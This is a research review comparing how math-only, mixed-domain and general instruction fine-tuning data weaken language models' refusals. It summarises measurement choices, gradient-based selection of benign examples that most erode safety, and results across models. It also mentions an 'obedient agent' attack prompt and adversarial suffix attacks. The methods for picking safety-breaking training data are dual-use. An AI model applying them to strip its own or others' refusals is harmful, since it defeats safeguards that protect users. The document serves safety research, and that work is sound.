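# Math-only versus mixed-domain training data and the loss of refusals in language models

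## What is being compared, and how safety loss is measured

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one job, such as solving mathematics problems or writing code. By that point, most chat models have learned to refuse requests for help with harmful activities such as fraud or making weapons. Fine-tuning can partly undo this learned refusal, even when the new examples are harmless.

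Researchers disagree about which harmless training examples weaken a model's refusals most. Some find that a math-only corpus (only mathematics problems and solutions) weakens them more than a mixed-domain corpus, which combines mathematics with code, science, puzzles or general tasks. Others find that mathematics has little effect and that ordinary helpful question-and-answer data weaken refusals much more. A third view is that the subject matters little compared with whether the answers contain long written-out reasoning.

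### How a model learns to refuse, and how training changes it

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. At that stage it will continue almost anything. Developers then add two kinds of training, which *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) calls instruction tuning and preference optimisation. In instruction tuning, the model imitates written answers to requests. In preference optimisation, it shifts towards the answers that human raters, or another model, liked better. When both include harmful requests paired with refusals, the result is what *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Below, "aligned model" means only a model with this training.

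The imitation stage of training greatly reduced unsafe answers in OLMo 3, an open model with published versions from each stage of its training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested these versions in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. Before any chat training, 39.0% of the model's answers to one set of harmful requests were unsafe. The figure was 3.0% after the imitation stage of the Instruct version and 3.9% in the finished model, after two more stages.

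Imitation also goes by the name supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it is the most common way to customise a model afterwards. Write θ for the weights of the aligned model and Δθ for the change that training makes. Given m examples, each with a system prompt s, a request u and a written answer a, SFT looks for the change that makes the written answers most probable:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

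The training loss has no term for refusals. If the training data contain no harmful requests, the loss does not penalize a change that destroys the model's refusals, as long as the change also makes the training answers more likely.

Many experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA of rank 16 trains two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original matrix. This means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used this rank for most of the 138 models they fine-tuned in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*.

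In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts at a problem, an automatic check passes or fails each one, and training makes the passing attempts more likely. The model learns from these attempts instead of imitating supplied answers, so the training text is "on-policy", meaning that the model being trained wrote it. Mathematics and code suit this method because a program can compare a final number with the known result or run the code.

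Models trained this way often write a reasoning trace, step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. A model can lay out a harmful plan in its trace and then refuse in its answer, so Latif and colleagues judge the safety of each separately.

This line of work began in 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over Alpaca and, separately, over Dolly, two collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. They counted how many of 330 harmful requests each model fulfilled. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly; GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. Deliberately harmful data had a much larger effect (ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 88.8%), but a customer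 with no bad intentions would not have used such data. Qi and colleagues suggested, but did not test, two causes: the model forgets its safety training, or training for helpfulness conflicts with it. Both models are now old, but the effect has since been found in Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and others.

### The kinds of training data

The corpora in these studies fall roughly into five kinds.

- Grade-school math. The standard set is GSM8K. A typical problem: a baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon, so how many in all? The solution is a few lines of arithmetic ending in 36.
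- Competition math. A problem might ask for the remainder when 7 to the power 2026 is divided by 100. The answer is 49, and finding it takes an idea (the last two digits of powers of 7 repeat every four steps) as well as arithmetic.
- Code, for example a request for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, with the program as the answer.
- General instructions, as in Alpaca and Dolly: suggest three ways to use less water at home. The answer is a short helpful list.
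- Mixed reasoning corpora. Here the remainder problem would sit beside a chemistry question, a logic riddle and a programming task, often with a long reasoning trace for each.

Cao and colleagues sort training datasets by form rather than subject. Instruction-style datasets contain many sorts of requests with direct, helpful answers. They include Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, which has the same form as Alpaca but covers only coding. Task-style datasets repeat one fixed task with a checkable answer. They include GSM8K and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Because GSM8K and Alpaca differ in both subject and form, a difference between their effects on safety may be due to mathematics or to form. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses to explain how to rob a bank. It still refuses after training on 1,600 GSM8K problems, but after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples,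 its answer starts with "Plan the heist".

The breadth of the safety loss, meaning how many kinds of harmful request and how many other safe behaviours it affects, is also separate from the breadth of the training data. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on insecure code alone made a model misbehave on matters unrelated to code. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the more varied Alpaca and Dolly datasets weakened refusals unevenly, most consistently for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, and less for other categories.

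A single percentage doesn't show how widely a loss of refusals spreads across topics. If a test has ten requests on each of 44 topics, a model that fulfils 44 of the 440 scores 10%, whether it fulfils one request on every topic or all ten on four topics and four on a fifth.

### The harmful compliance rate

Nearly every study reports the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. Papers call it attack success rate, misalignment rate, unsafe rate or harmfulness rate; "harmful compliance rate" will serve for all of them. Slightly simplified from the definition that Mazeika and colleagues give, it is

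$$\text{rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(x_i,\ f_T(x_i)\big)$$

where x is a request, f_T(x) is the model's answer cut off after T tokens, and c is 1 if a judge counts the answer as harmful compliance and 0 if not. The experimenter chooses the requests, the cut-off and the judge, and each choice can move the result.

Five request sets recur across studies. Qi and colleagues built the one that later papers call HEx-PHI. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) built StrongREJECT, described in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, partly because they were dissatisfied with older sets such as AdvBench.

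| Set | Requests | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | Model-written and repetitive; 24 ask how to make a bomb |
| HEx-PHI | 330 | 30 in each of 11 categories from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies |
| HarmBench | 510, of which 400 text-only | Seven categories; 100 requests ask for copyrighted text |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | Six categories; specific questions with checkable answers |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | Ten on each of 44 topics, from harassment to unqualified legal advice |

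An aligned model is expected to refuse more of the prompts in some sets than in others. On SORRY-Bench, most of the models that Xie and colleagues tested gave legal advice freely, and GPT-4o, an aligned model by any ordinary standard, fulfilled 30% of the requests, a rate that would be alarming on AdvBench.

Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the cut-off could shift the rate by up to 30% when responses were judged by a simple phrase search, so they fixed it at 512 tokens. Cao and colleagues used 128.

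The judge is now usually another language model, and judges draw the line in different places. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s, so an answer that contains prohibited material but does not quite do what the user wanted can get a 4 and drop out of the rate. Xie and colleagues count any answer with substantial content that helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology or a lecture. The judge prompt of Cao and colleagues also counts partial help, but has separate labels for deflection and for incoherent text. StrongREJECT gives a graded score instead of a yes or no:

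$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

with the last two terms rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer that does not refuse, with 0.5 for specificity and 0.75 for convincingness, scores 0.625. A rambling non-answer scores close to zero.

The differences between scoring methods are large enough to hide the effect under study. Qi and colleagues scored the same answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned for one pass over Alpaca, with several tools. The harmful share was 44.55% according to a search for stock refusal phrases, 31.8% according to the GPT-4 judge and 1.81% according to OpenAI's moderation tool. The moderation tool looks for toxic or explicit language, so it can miss politely worded instructions for a scam. Phrase search errs the other way because it counts any answer without a stock refusal as compliance. It would count a math-tuned model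 as complying even if the model answered a harmful request with irrelevant arithmetic. Souly and colleagues found that phrase search overstated harm by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with human labels.

Measured rates can change with the wording of the judge's instructions, even when the judge model stays the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave one judge model twelve wordings of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The measured rate for one tested model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% on identical answers. The ranking of models was more stable, with the most and least compliant keeping their places under every wording and those in the middle swapping. A 15% rate in one paper therefore can't be meaningfully compared with a 25% rate in another, but a large gap within one paper, under one judge,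 probably reflects a real difference.

A judge can make different errors on different models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which the expected rate from one judge is too low for one system (46%) and too high for another (60%). This could distort comparisons of training domains, because models fine-tuned on worked solutions write differently from models fine-tuned on chatty advice. Checking a sample of each fine-tuned model's answers by hand would help. Cao and colleagues instead used a second judge model, which agreed with the first on 98.7% of the answers from LoRA-trained models, but two judges can share a bias.

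### Sampling error and repeated runs

A rate from a finite set of requests is an estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting its standard error, and for a share p of n independent requests this is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. At a rate of 10% on 300 requests,

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{300}}\approx 0.017$$

or about 1.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6.6% to 13.4%. Two models that both score near 10% on separate samples of that size need to differ by about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. (If both answer the same requests, a paired comparison can often do better.) Larger tests do not remove the problem: *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, notes that a 2-point gap in accuracy is often within the noise even with a few thousand items.

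That formula covers only the variation from the choice of requests. Training is also random, for instance in the order of the examples. Cao and colleagues repeated each LoRA run with three random seeds, and the three rates differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A 4-point gap between one model trained on mathematics and one trained on code is therefore very weak evidence that the training data made the difference.

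### What must be equal before the domain gets the credit

Suppose a gap survives all this. It still belongs to the domain only if the two training runs were alike in everything else that matters:

- The starting model and training method. Before any fine-tuning, Cao and colleagues measured 0.7% harmful compliance in Llama-3.1-8B and 24.3% in Ministral-8B. Training all the weights also did more damage than LoRA.
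- The number of examples and of tokens. A GSM8K solution is a few lines long and a reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, so equal numbers of examples can mean very unequal amounts of text.
- Training steps, epochs (passes over the data), batch size and learning rate. In the Alpaca runs of Qi and colleagues, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more harm. More epochs did not: GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% after one to 23.0% after five, probably because an overfitted model gets worse at answering anything.
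- The answer format: a bare result, a worked solution or direct help, and the length of any reasoning trace. The format of the test prompt matters as well. Xie and colleagues found that Llama-2 and Gemma complied notably more often when the tester left out the markers that normally surround a user's message.
- The author of the answers. People wrote Dolly, an OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's answers, and in RLVR the model writes its own. Imitating a stranger's style may change a model more than the mathematics does.
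- Safety examples hidden in the data. A general corpus may contain some refusals where a set of word problems has none; Qi and colleagues took such examples out of Alpaca and Dolly before training.

Comparisons between released models fail most of these conditions. Latif and colleagues acknowledge that their own comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the Think and Instruct versions of OLMo 3, which share a base model, differ in training data and objectives. The LoRA experiments of Cao and colleagues are much better controlled, with the same starting models, 1,600 examples and 200 steps for every dataset. But their GSM8K and Alpaca runs still differ in subject, form, authorship and amount of text.

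## The case that math data weakens refusal more than varied data

The claim that math data is unusually damaging began with He, Xia and Henderson (2024). In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, they investigated which harmless examples in Alpaca and Dolly cause the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues had found. They built a method for ranking examples by likely damage, noticed a lot of arithmetic near the top, and then tested math examples directly. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 math examples raised its harmful compliance rate from 0% to 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for 100 random examples from the same dataset.

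The strongest argument the evidence allows is that a small share of a harmless dataset causes most of the loss of refusals, and that math examples are common in that share. A varied corpus dilutes those examples with safer material, so training on a math-only corpus should weaken refusal more for the same number of examples.

### Ranking harmless examples by their gradients

Training on an example shifts each of the model's weights a little. The gradient g(z) is a list of numbers, one per weight, that sets the size and direction of those shifts for an example z. With a learning rate η, one training step on z alone moves the weights from θ to θ′ = θ − ηg(z). The step also changes the loss on every other example. For an example z′, the loss falls by about

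$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta')\approx \eta\,\langle g(z),\,g(z')\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. In a toy model with two weights, the gradients (1, 2) and (3, −1) give 3 − 2 = 1, so a step on one example lowers the loss on the other. The gradients (−1, 2) and (3, −1) give −5, and the step raises it. Now let z′ be a harmful request with a harmful answer. A positive product means that training on z makes the harmful answer more likely, even if z only converts miles to kilometres.

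He and colleagues turned this into a ranking:

1. They computed a gradient for every candidate example from the first ten tokens of its answer, which usually show whether the model is refusing. They scaled the gradients to equal length, because otherwise the ranking favoured short examples.
2. They took ten requests about illegal activities, each with a harmful answer, and averaged the ten gradients. This average, g_harm, is the harmful anchor.
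3. They paired the same ten requests with safe answers, both stock refusals and more varied explanations for declining, and averaged again to get the safe anchor, g_safe.
4. They gave each candidate the score below and kept the 100 highest.

$$\text{score}(z)=\langle g(z),\,g_{\text{harm}}\rangle-\langle g(z),\,g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

The ranking did not work without the safe anchor. With the harmful anchor alone, the top 100 Alpaca examples led to 46.6% harmful compliance and the bottom 100 to 53.1%, the reverse of the intended order. With both anchors, the top 100 led to 66.5% and the bottom 100 to 3.8%. The top 100 harmless examples therefore led to about as much harmful compliance as 100 openly harmful ones, which gave 65.8%.

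That supports the first step of the argument, as do results from *DataShield* (2026), a later method that ranks examples by how far they push the model's internal states towards compliance. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples left models safer than they were before any fine-tuning.

The evidence that math examples are common among the damaging ones is weaker. When He and colleagues built the anchors from hate speech instead of illegal activities, 32 of the top 100 Alpaca examples were math or unit-conversion questions. With the illegal-activities anchors, 45 of the top 100 were requests for lists. These results led them to test math and lists separately.

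### Math, lists and random examples compared

He et al. picked math examples from Alpaca by searching for words such as "Calculate" and "Convert", and list examples by searching for phrases such as "Give a list of". They trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on 100 examples of each kind, with five passes over the data and batches of 20. Then they gave each model the 520 AdvBench requests and had GPT-3.5 score the answers from 1 to 5. Each rate is the share of answers that scored 5, averaged over five random seeds.

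| Training data | Harmful compliance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 13.0% | 8.6 |
| 100 Alpaca lists | 39.4% | 7.0 |
| 100 Alpaca math examples | 56.3% | 10.0 |
| 100 random GSM8K problems | 41.0% | 17.5 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples, answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% | 5.4 |
| All of Alpaca | 34.6% | 9.2 |
| All of Dolly | 44.8% | 8.2 |

The comparison within Alpaca is better controlled than most in this literature. The math, list and random examples come from one dataset, so the same OpenAI model wrote all the answers, and the number of examples and training steps is the same. The gap between math and random examples is 43 points with a standard error of about 6, far too large to be seed noise. Training on the 100 math examples also weakened refusal more in 25 weight updates than training on all of Alpaca did in about 400 (one pass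 over some 50,000 examples in batches of 128).

GSM8K gives the claim some support from outside Alpaca, but the estimate is imprecise. The gap between GSM8K and random Alpaca is 28 points, with a standard deviation of 17.5 over only five runs, so a 95% interval for the gap runs from about 7 points to nearly 50. GSM8K also does not exceed all general data. The full Dolly dataset gave 44.8%, although the comparison is loose because the training settings differed.

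### The proposed cause

He et al. offer two conjectures about why training on math might weaken refusal. One rests on the cosine between gradients, which measures how similar their directions are, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The cosine with the harmful examples was 0.05 for lists and 0.01 for GSM8K, while random selections averaged −0.04. On this account, a training step on lists or math moves the weights very slightly in the direction that harmful training would, and a step on random examples moves them slightly away from it.

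These cosines are tiny, but the difference from random data is probably real, since five random samples varied by only about 0.003. More seriously, the cosines do not predict the size of the damage. By this measure, lists are five times as similar to harmful data as GSM8K is, yet the two led to nearly the same compliance (39.4% and 41.0%). The cosines were also measured only at the start of training, and gradients change as the weights change.

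The other conjecture is that training on lists and calculations, which never open with an apology, teaches the model to start answers with "1." or a number, and that this habit carries over to harmful requests. Earlier work had suggested that refusal training mostly affects how an answer opens, so that a model goes on to refuse if it has begun with "I'm sorry, but" and tends to help if it has begun with something else.

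### Mathematics or the form of the answer

The list-rewriting experiment closely fits the conjecture about first words. He and colleagues took 100 random Alpaca examples and changed only the format of the answers. In one example, the only change to a persuasive essay about voting is a "1." in front of it. The data still covered Alpaca's usual mix of subjects, but harmful compliance rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, nearly the same as the math result. If a formatting change can do this to varied data, the damage from Alpaca's math examples might have little to do with mathematics.

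The examples also give reason to doubt that the 56.3% applies to a modern math-only corpus. They are short answers to simple problems. One problem is to find the largest of five numbers, and the answer is a single sentence naming 25. Another is to add 2 and 6. A third is to find x when 4x + 2y = 10, which has no single solution, but the answer gives x = 2 as the solution after an algebra mistake. These examples have little in common with competition problems, and even less with the long reasoning traces in current math corpora.

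GSM8K partly addresses this objection. Its problems are real word problems with solutions several lines long, so very short answers cannot fully explain the weaker refusals. But GSM8K also has a rigid format, and no run in the paper keeps the problems fixed while varying how the solutions are written. Such a run would separate the effect of mathematics from that of format much more directly.

The choice of math problems also matters a great deal. After training on the 100 GSM8K problems with the highest gradient scores, the model fulfilled 53.4% of the harmful requests. After training on the 100 with the lowest scores, it fulfilled 19.4%. Accuracy on new GSM8K problems was similar in both cases (21.0% and 19.2%, up from 18.4% before training). The 34-point difference within one math dataset is larger than the 28-point difference between GSM8K and random Alpaca examples. He and colleagues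 say that results varied a lot between seeds and that the harm depends on which math questions are selected.

Training on the top 100 GSM8K problems also did much less harm with batches of 50 than with batches of 10 or 20. The paper's explanation is that small batches stay closer to the gradients of single examples, which the ranking measures. But larger batches also mean fewer updates. Five passes took 10 updates with batches of 50 and 50 updates with batches of 10, and this difference alone could account for a good part of the effect.

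### Full GSM8K training and the prompt template

Anyone training a model to improve at mathematics would use far more than a hundred examples. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained the same Llama-2-7B-Chat on the full GSM8K training set for six passes, with three random seeds. They varied the prompt template, the fixed text around each question. The templates included a plain chat format, the Alpaca wording, and a chat format that opens with Meta's safety prompt, an instruction to be helpful and avoid harmful content.

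On AdvBench, with the same template in training and testing, harmful compliance was between 0.26% and 10.83%. This is hard to reconcile with the 41.0% measured after training on only 100 GSM8K problems, with the same model and the same 520 requests. The two groups used different judges and training settings, and either could explain the gap. At the least, training on GSM8K does not consistently produce a rate as high as 41.0%.

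Lyu and colleagues suspected that AdvBench missed some of the damage, so they wrote DirectHarm4, 400 blunt requests about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation, topics where fine-tuned models had complied readily. After GSM8K training, compliance rates on DirectHarm4 ranged from 11.0% with the plain chat format to 57.5% with the Alpaca wording and no chat markers. Changing only the template therefore moved the rate by 46.5 points, slightly more than the gap between math and random examples in Alpaca.

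They also trained on two datasets outside mathematics. OpenOrca contains mixed-domain questions with explanations by ChatGPT or GPT-4, and ChatDoctor contains conversations between patients and doctors. The table gives DirectHarm4 rates before and after training, with the same template throughout.

| Template | GSM8K | OpenOrca | ChatDoctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 2.75% → 11.00% | 2.75% → 36.25% | 4.50% → 3.05% |
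| Alpaca wording with chat markers | 4.75% → 46.42% | 4.75% → 44.75% | 3.85% → 3.05% |
| Chat with safety prompt | 0.00% → 18.08% | 0.75% → 21.50% | 1.05% → 3.75% |

On these figures, the mixed corpus did about as much harm as the math-only one under two templates and over three times as much under the third. The comparison is uneven because OpenOrca supplied 600,000 examples for one pass at a lower learning rate, its results come from a single run, and ChatDoctor training used LoRA. Still, the figures don't support the claim that varied data does less harm, and Cao and colleagues' grid of 138 fine-tuned models shows the opposite. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also reports harm that was not specific to mathematics. Harmful compliance in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B rose after training on GSM8K, on code, and on SST2, a set of sentences to label as positive or negative.

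Much of the lost refusal also seems to be recoverable. When Lyu and colleagues trained on GSM8K with the plain chat format and added the safety prompt only at test time, the model complied with 1.08% of DirectHarm4 requests, compared with 18.08% when they used the safety prompt in both training and testing. GSM8K accuracy was slightly lower, at 30.0% instead of 33.5%. This suggests that the model could still refuse but had learned to answer anything in the format of its training questions.

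In a smaller experiment in the paper that supports the same point, Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 requests that begin like a GSM8K word problem, such as one about buying beer for a party, and end by asking for a social media post that encourages something dangerous, such as drunk driving. With the plain chat format, the original model fulfilled 4% of them and the GSM8K-trained model fulfilled 22%. With the Alpaca wording in chat markers, the rates were 4% and 41%. Mixing about 2,500 harmful requests with safe answers into the training data nearly eliminated compliance on DirectHarm4, whose requests look much like the added ones, but compliance on the disguised word problems was still 12% to 14%.

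Results for GPT-3.5 Turbo could suggest either that math training is harmless or that it severely weakens refusals, depending on which run is reported. After one pass over GSM8K with the plain format, the model's DirectHarm4 rate fell from 27.25% to 22.75%. With the safety prompt in both training and testing, the rate rose from 0.75% to 27.0%.

### Damaging examples that are not mathematics

If format explains much of the math result, examples with an unusual form should be damaging whatever their subject. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*. They dropped both anchors and looked for outliers, meaning examples that would strongly change an aligned model's weights. Their first score was the inner product of an example's gradient with itself, ⟨g(z), g(z)⟩.

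Over 90% of the 100 examples with the highest scores had extremely short answers, such as "Four" for the number of strings on a violin. So Guan and colleagues tested length on its own and found that random examples with answers of fewer than four tokens were also very damaging. A model trained on one-token answers responded to a request for an addictive medicine with only the name of a drug. They again attribute the damage to the opening of the answer, because training on answers of one or two tokens acts on exactly the tokens where refusals begin.

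This may account for part of the Alpaca math result, since many of those answers are short too. But shortness is not necessary. One-word answers are of limited use to a criminal, so Guan and colleagues changed the score to favour longer ones:

$$\text{score}(z)=\log\big(\langle g(z),g(z)\rangle+1\big)+\log\big(\text{answer length}+1\big)$$

Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples chosen this way raised its average harmfulness score on the HEx-PHI requests to 3.47 with Alpaca and 3.71 with Dolly, on a scale from 1 to 5. The two-anchor method of He and colleagues gave 3.52 and 3.40, while random examples left the model at 1.13 and 1.21, about where it started. The selected Dolly examples printed in the paper are not mathematics problems. They include a summary of a Bronze Age culture, a list of Greek terms from a passage on Plato, and the title of a song.

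So general data contains examples just as damaging as the math ones, and a few are enough to have an effect. When selected examples made up only 1% of a 2,000-example Dolly training set, the model still became clearly more harmful than one trained on a purely random set. This counts against the dilution step in the argument, because it suggests that a varied corpus can contain enough damaging examples to matter even when most of it is safe. Guan and colleagues did not test their method on a math-only corpus, so the most relevant comparison is missing.

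### The gradient argument on a modern training set

Earlier safety studies used gradient ranking only on smaller datasets, since computing a gradient for each example takes a lot of compute. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, reduced the compute needed by compressing the gradients and using only the last four blocks of a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B. They scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning mixture, by similarity to unsafe answers, and removed the 20% that were most similar.

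The filter removed less than 20% of the math, but it should have removed more than that if mathematics as such pushed models towards harmful answers. The rates were 7.9% for NuminaMath, which is harder mathematics solved with the help of Python, 17.2% for a set of invented word problems about various characters, and 19.4% for GSM8K-style problems. The filter removed 31.9% of No Robots, a general instruction set, and 17.3% of CodeAlpaca, which was close to the rates for the simpler math.

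Within the math sets, the filter removed "narrative arithmetic" more often than solutions that set up equations and simplify them step by step. Reddy and colleagues use the term for solutions that work through quantities in a series of everyday sentences and quickly reach a result. They tentatively suggest that direct answers reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, whatever the subject. This would fit both the terse Alpaca calculations and the low rate for NuminaMath, but they describe the patterns as "suggestive rather than established".

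These removal rates may be unreliable, because the score uses only unsafe answers, with no safe anchor, and similar one-sided rankings had failed in the 2024 experiments. Still, the filter as a whole did work. Reddy and colleagues trained three small models on the remaining 80% of the data and attacked them with harmful requests followed by a computer-optimised string of text. Compared with training on all of Tulu 3, filtering lowered the attack's success rate from 47.7% to 37.0% for Qwen, from 38.0% to 30.3% for Llama and from 48.3% to 41.3% for Olmo. Their version of the two-anchor filter from 2024, with the same share removed, gave 46.3%, 35.3% and 49.0%, little or no improvement.

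A filter can work even if some kinds of examples it removes are harmless. Testing this for mathematics would require training one model on narrative arithmetic and another on algebraic solutions, with equal amounts of text, and comparing their refusals. Reddy and colleagues have released their data and proposed experiments of this sort, but have not run them.

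## The case that general instruction data weakens refusal more than math

Cao and colleagues ran a much larger comparison than the 2024 one and found almost the opposite ranking of harmless data. They fine-tuned eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on Alpaca, Dolly, Code-Alpaca, GSM8K and MedQA. They used LoRA to train every combination with three random seeds, making one pass over 1,600 examples each time. Another 18 runs trained all the weights, for a total of 138. General instruction data weakened refusals in nearly every run, while math word problems left them intact in seven of the eight models.

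The table shows the percentage of 288 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench that each model fulfilled, averaged over the three LoRA runs.

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 46.9 | 45.2 | 38.9 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 25.6 | 28.3 | 28.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 65.7 | 49.5 | 82.5 | 23.7 | 24.4 |
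| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 20.6 | 14.1 | 14.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 23.0 | 38.2 | 9.0 | 28.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 20.6 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 17.0 | 19.0 | 15.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7 | 19.3 | 15.2 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Cao and colleagues count a run as weakening refusal if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points, or about 29 requests. On the first seven models, all 21 Alpaca runs met this threshold, as did 18 of the 21 Dolly runs and 15 of the 21 Code-Alpaca runs. The median rise was 22 points for both Alpaca and Dolly, and 15 for Code-Alpaca. In the other nine runs, compliance still rose by 2 to 10 points. The last model in the table, a mixture of experts that uses only part of its network for each token, followed the same pattern.

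The exception is OLMo-2-13B, where GSM8K raised compliance by 23 to 35 points, about as much as the general instructions in Alpaca (18 to 28) and far more than Code-Alpaca (6 to 11). The increase appeared with all three seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but Cao and colleagues do not offer another. Not all narrow training has this effect on OLMo-2-13B, since its compliance was only 0.3% after training on MedQA.

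Of the three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on Alpaca, the one that wrote a plan for robbing a bank fulfilled the most test requests, 170 of 288 (59.0%). The other two, trained with different seeds, fulfilled 34.4% and 47.2%. Each version trained on GSM8K fulfilled only one request.

Even at 59%, the loss of refusals was far from complete. The same Alpaca-trained model listed tools for scraping email addresses but refused to explain how to steal personal information for fraud. When asked how to grow antibiotic-resistant *E. coli* at home, it replied that this was not recommended, which the judge counted as a refusal.

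### Narrow data with opposite effects

A narrow subject is not enough to weaken refusals. Code-Alpaca, which covers only coding, is about as narrow as GSM8K, a set of math word problems, but it weakened refusals in most runs and GSM8K did not. Code-Alpaca did more damage than either of the general datasets in Ministral-8B and about as much in Qwen3-8B. MedQA, which covers only medicine, did almost no damage.

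The grid has no dataset that covers many subjects with a single kind of task. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tested such a dataset earlier, on an older model, in *Do as I do (Safely)*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. The model's compliance stayed at 0% on one set of harmful requests and fell slightly on another, from 19% to 16%.

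Broad data can therefore weaken refusals (Alpaca) or leave them intact (MMLU), and narrow data can also do either (Code-Alpaca and GSM8K, respectively). The number of subjects a dataset covers is a poor predictor of how much it weakens refusals, at least for datasets of these kinds.

### Open requests and fixed tasks

Cao and colleagues organised their grid by instruction-style and task-style data, a division that comes from Eiras and colleagues. Task data need not be closed-ended, as long as a grader can check the final answer. Some task datasets, such as GSM8K, allow a free-form solution before the answer, and others allow only a choice between options.

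Eiras and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass over each of seven task datasets, using LoRA and the usual prompt format for each dataset. They then tested it on Harmful Instructions, which comes from AdvBench, and on Harmful Questions. After training on any of the datasets, the model complied with 0% of Harmful Instructions and between 14% and 18% of Harmful Questions, compared with 19% of Harmful Questions for the original model. They conclude that a well-meaning customer is unlikely to make a model harmful by accident with data of this kind.

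Their comparison with instruction data is weaker because they took the Alpaca and Dolly rates from Qi and colleagues, who used different requests and a different judge, instead of training on those datasets themselves. The grid from Cao and colleagues is much better evidence for a difference between math and instruction data, because it applies one recipe and one test to both.

However, Eiras and colleagues ran an experiment that changed the form of the data but kept the subject. They had another model, Llama-2 13B, rewrite each question as a command and each answer as a full response. For instance, a multiple-choice question about a field extension in algebra became an instruction to determine its degree, and the answer changed from a single letter to a sentence stating the result. In a separate condition, they kept the tasks but placed them in a prompt that describes the model as an "Absolutely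 Obedient Agent". Qi and colleagues had devised that prompt as an attack.

The table lists compliance on Harmful Instructions first, then on Harmful Questions. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, and WinoGrande tests sentence completion.

| Training data | Usual format | Rewritten as instructions | Obedient-agent prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0% / 17% | 2.1% / 29% | 45.4% / 59% |
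| MMLU | 0% / 16% | 13.1% / 59% | 3.3% / 14% |
| PIQA | 0% / 14% | 64.4% / 75% | 8.3% / 25% |
| WinoGrande | 0% / 15% | 39.0% / 33% | 39.4% / 74% |

The PIQA result recurs in other models. Rewritten PIQA examples raised compliance on Harmful Instructions from 0% to 64.0% in Llama-3 8B and from 0% to 29.4% in GPT-3.5. Data about household objects became very damaging when it was rewritten as requests and helpful replies.

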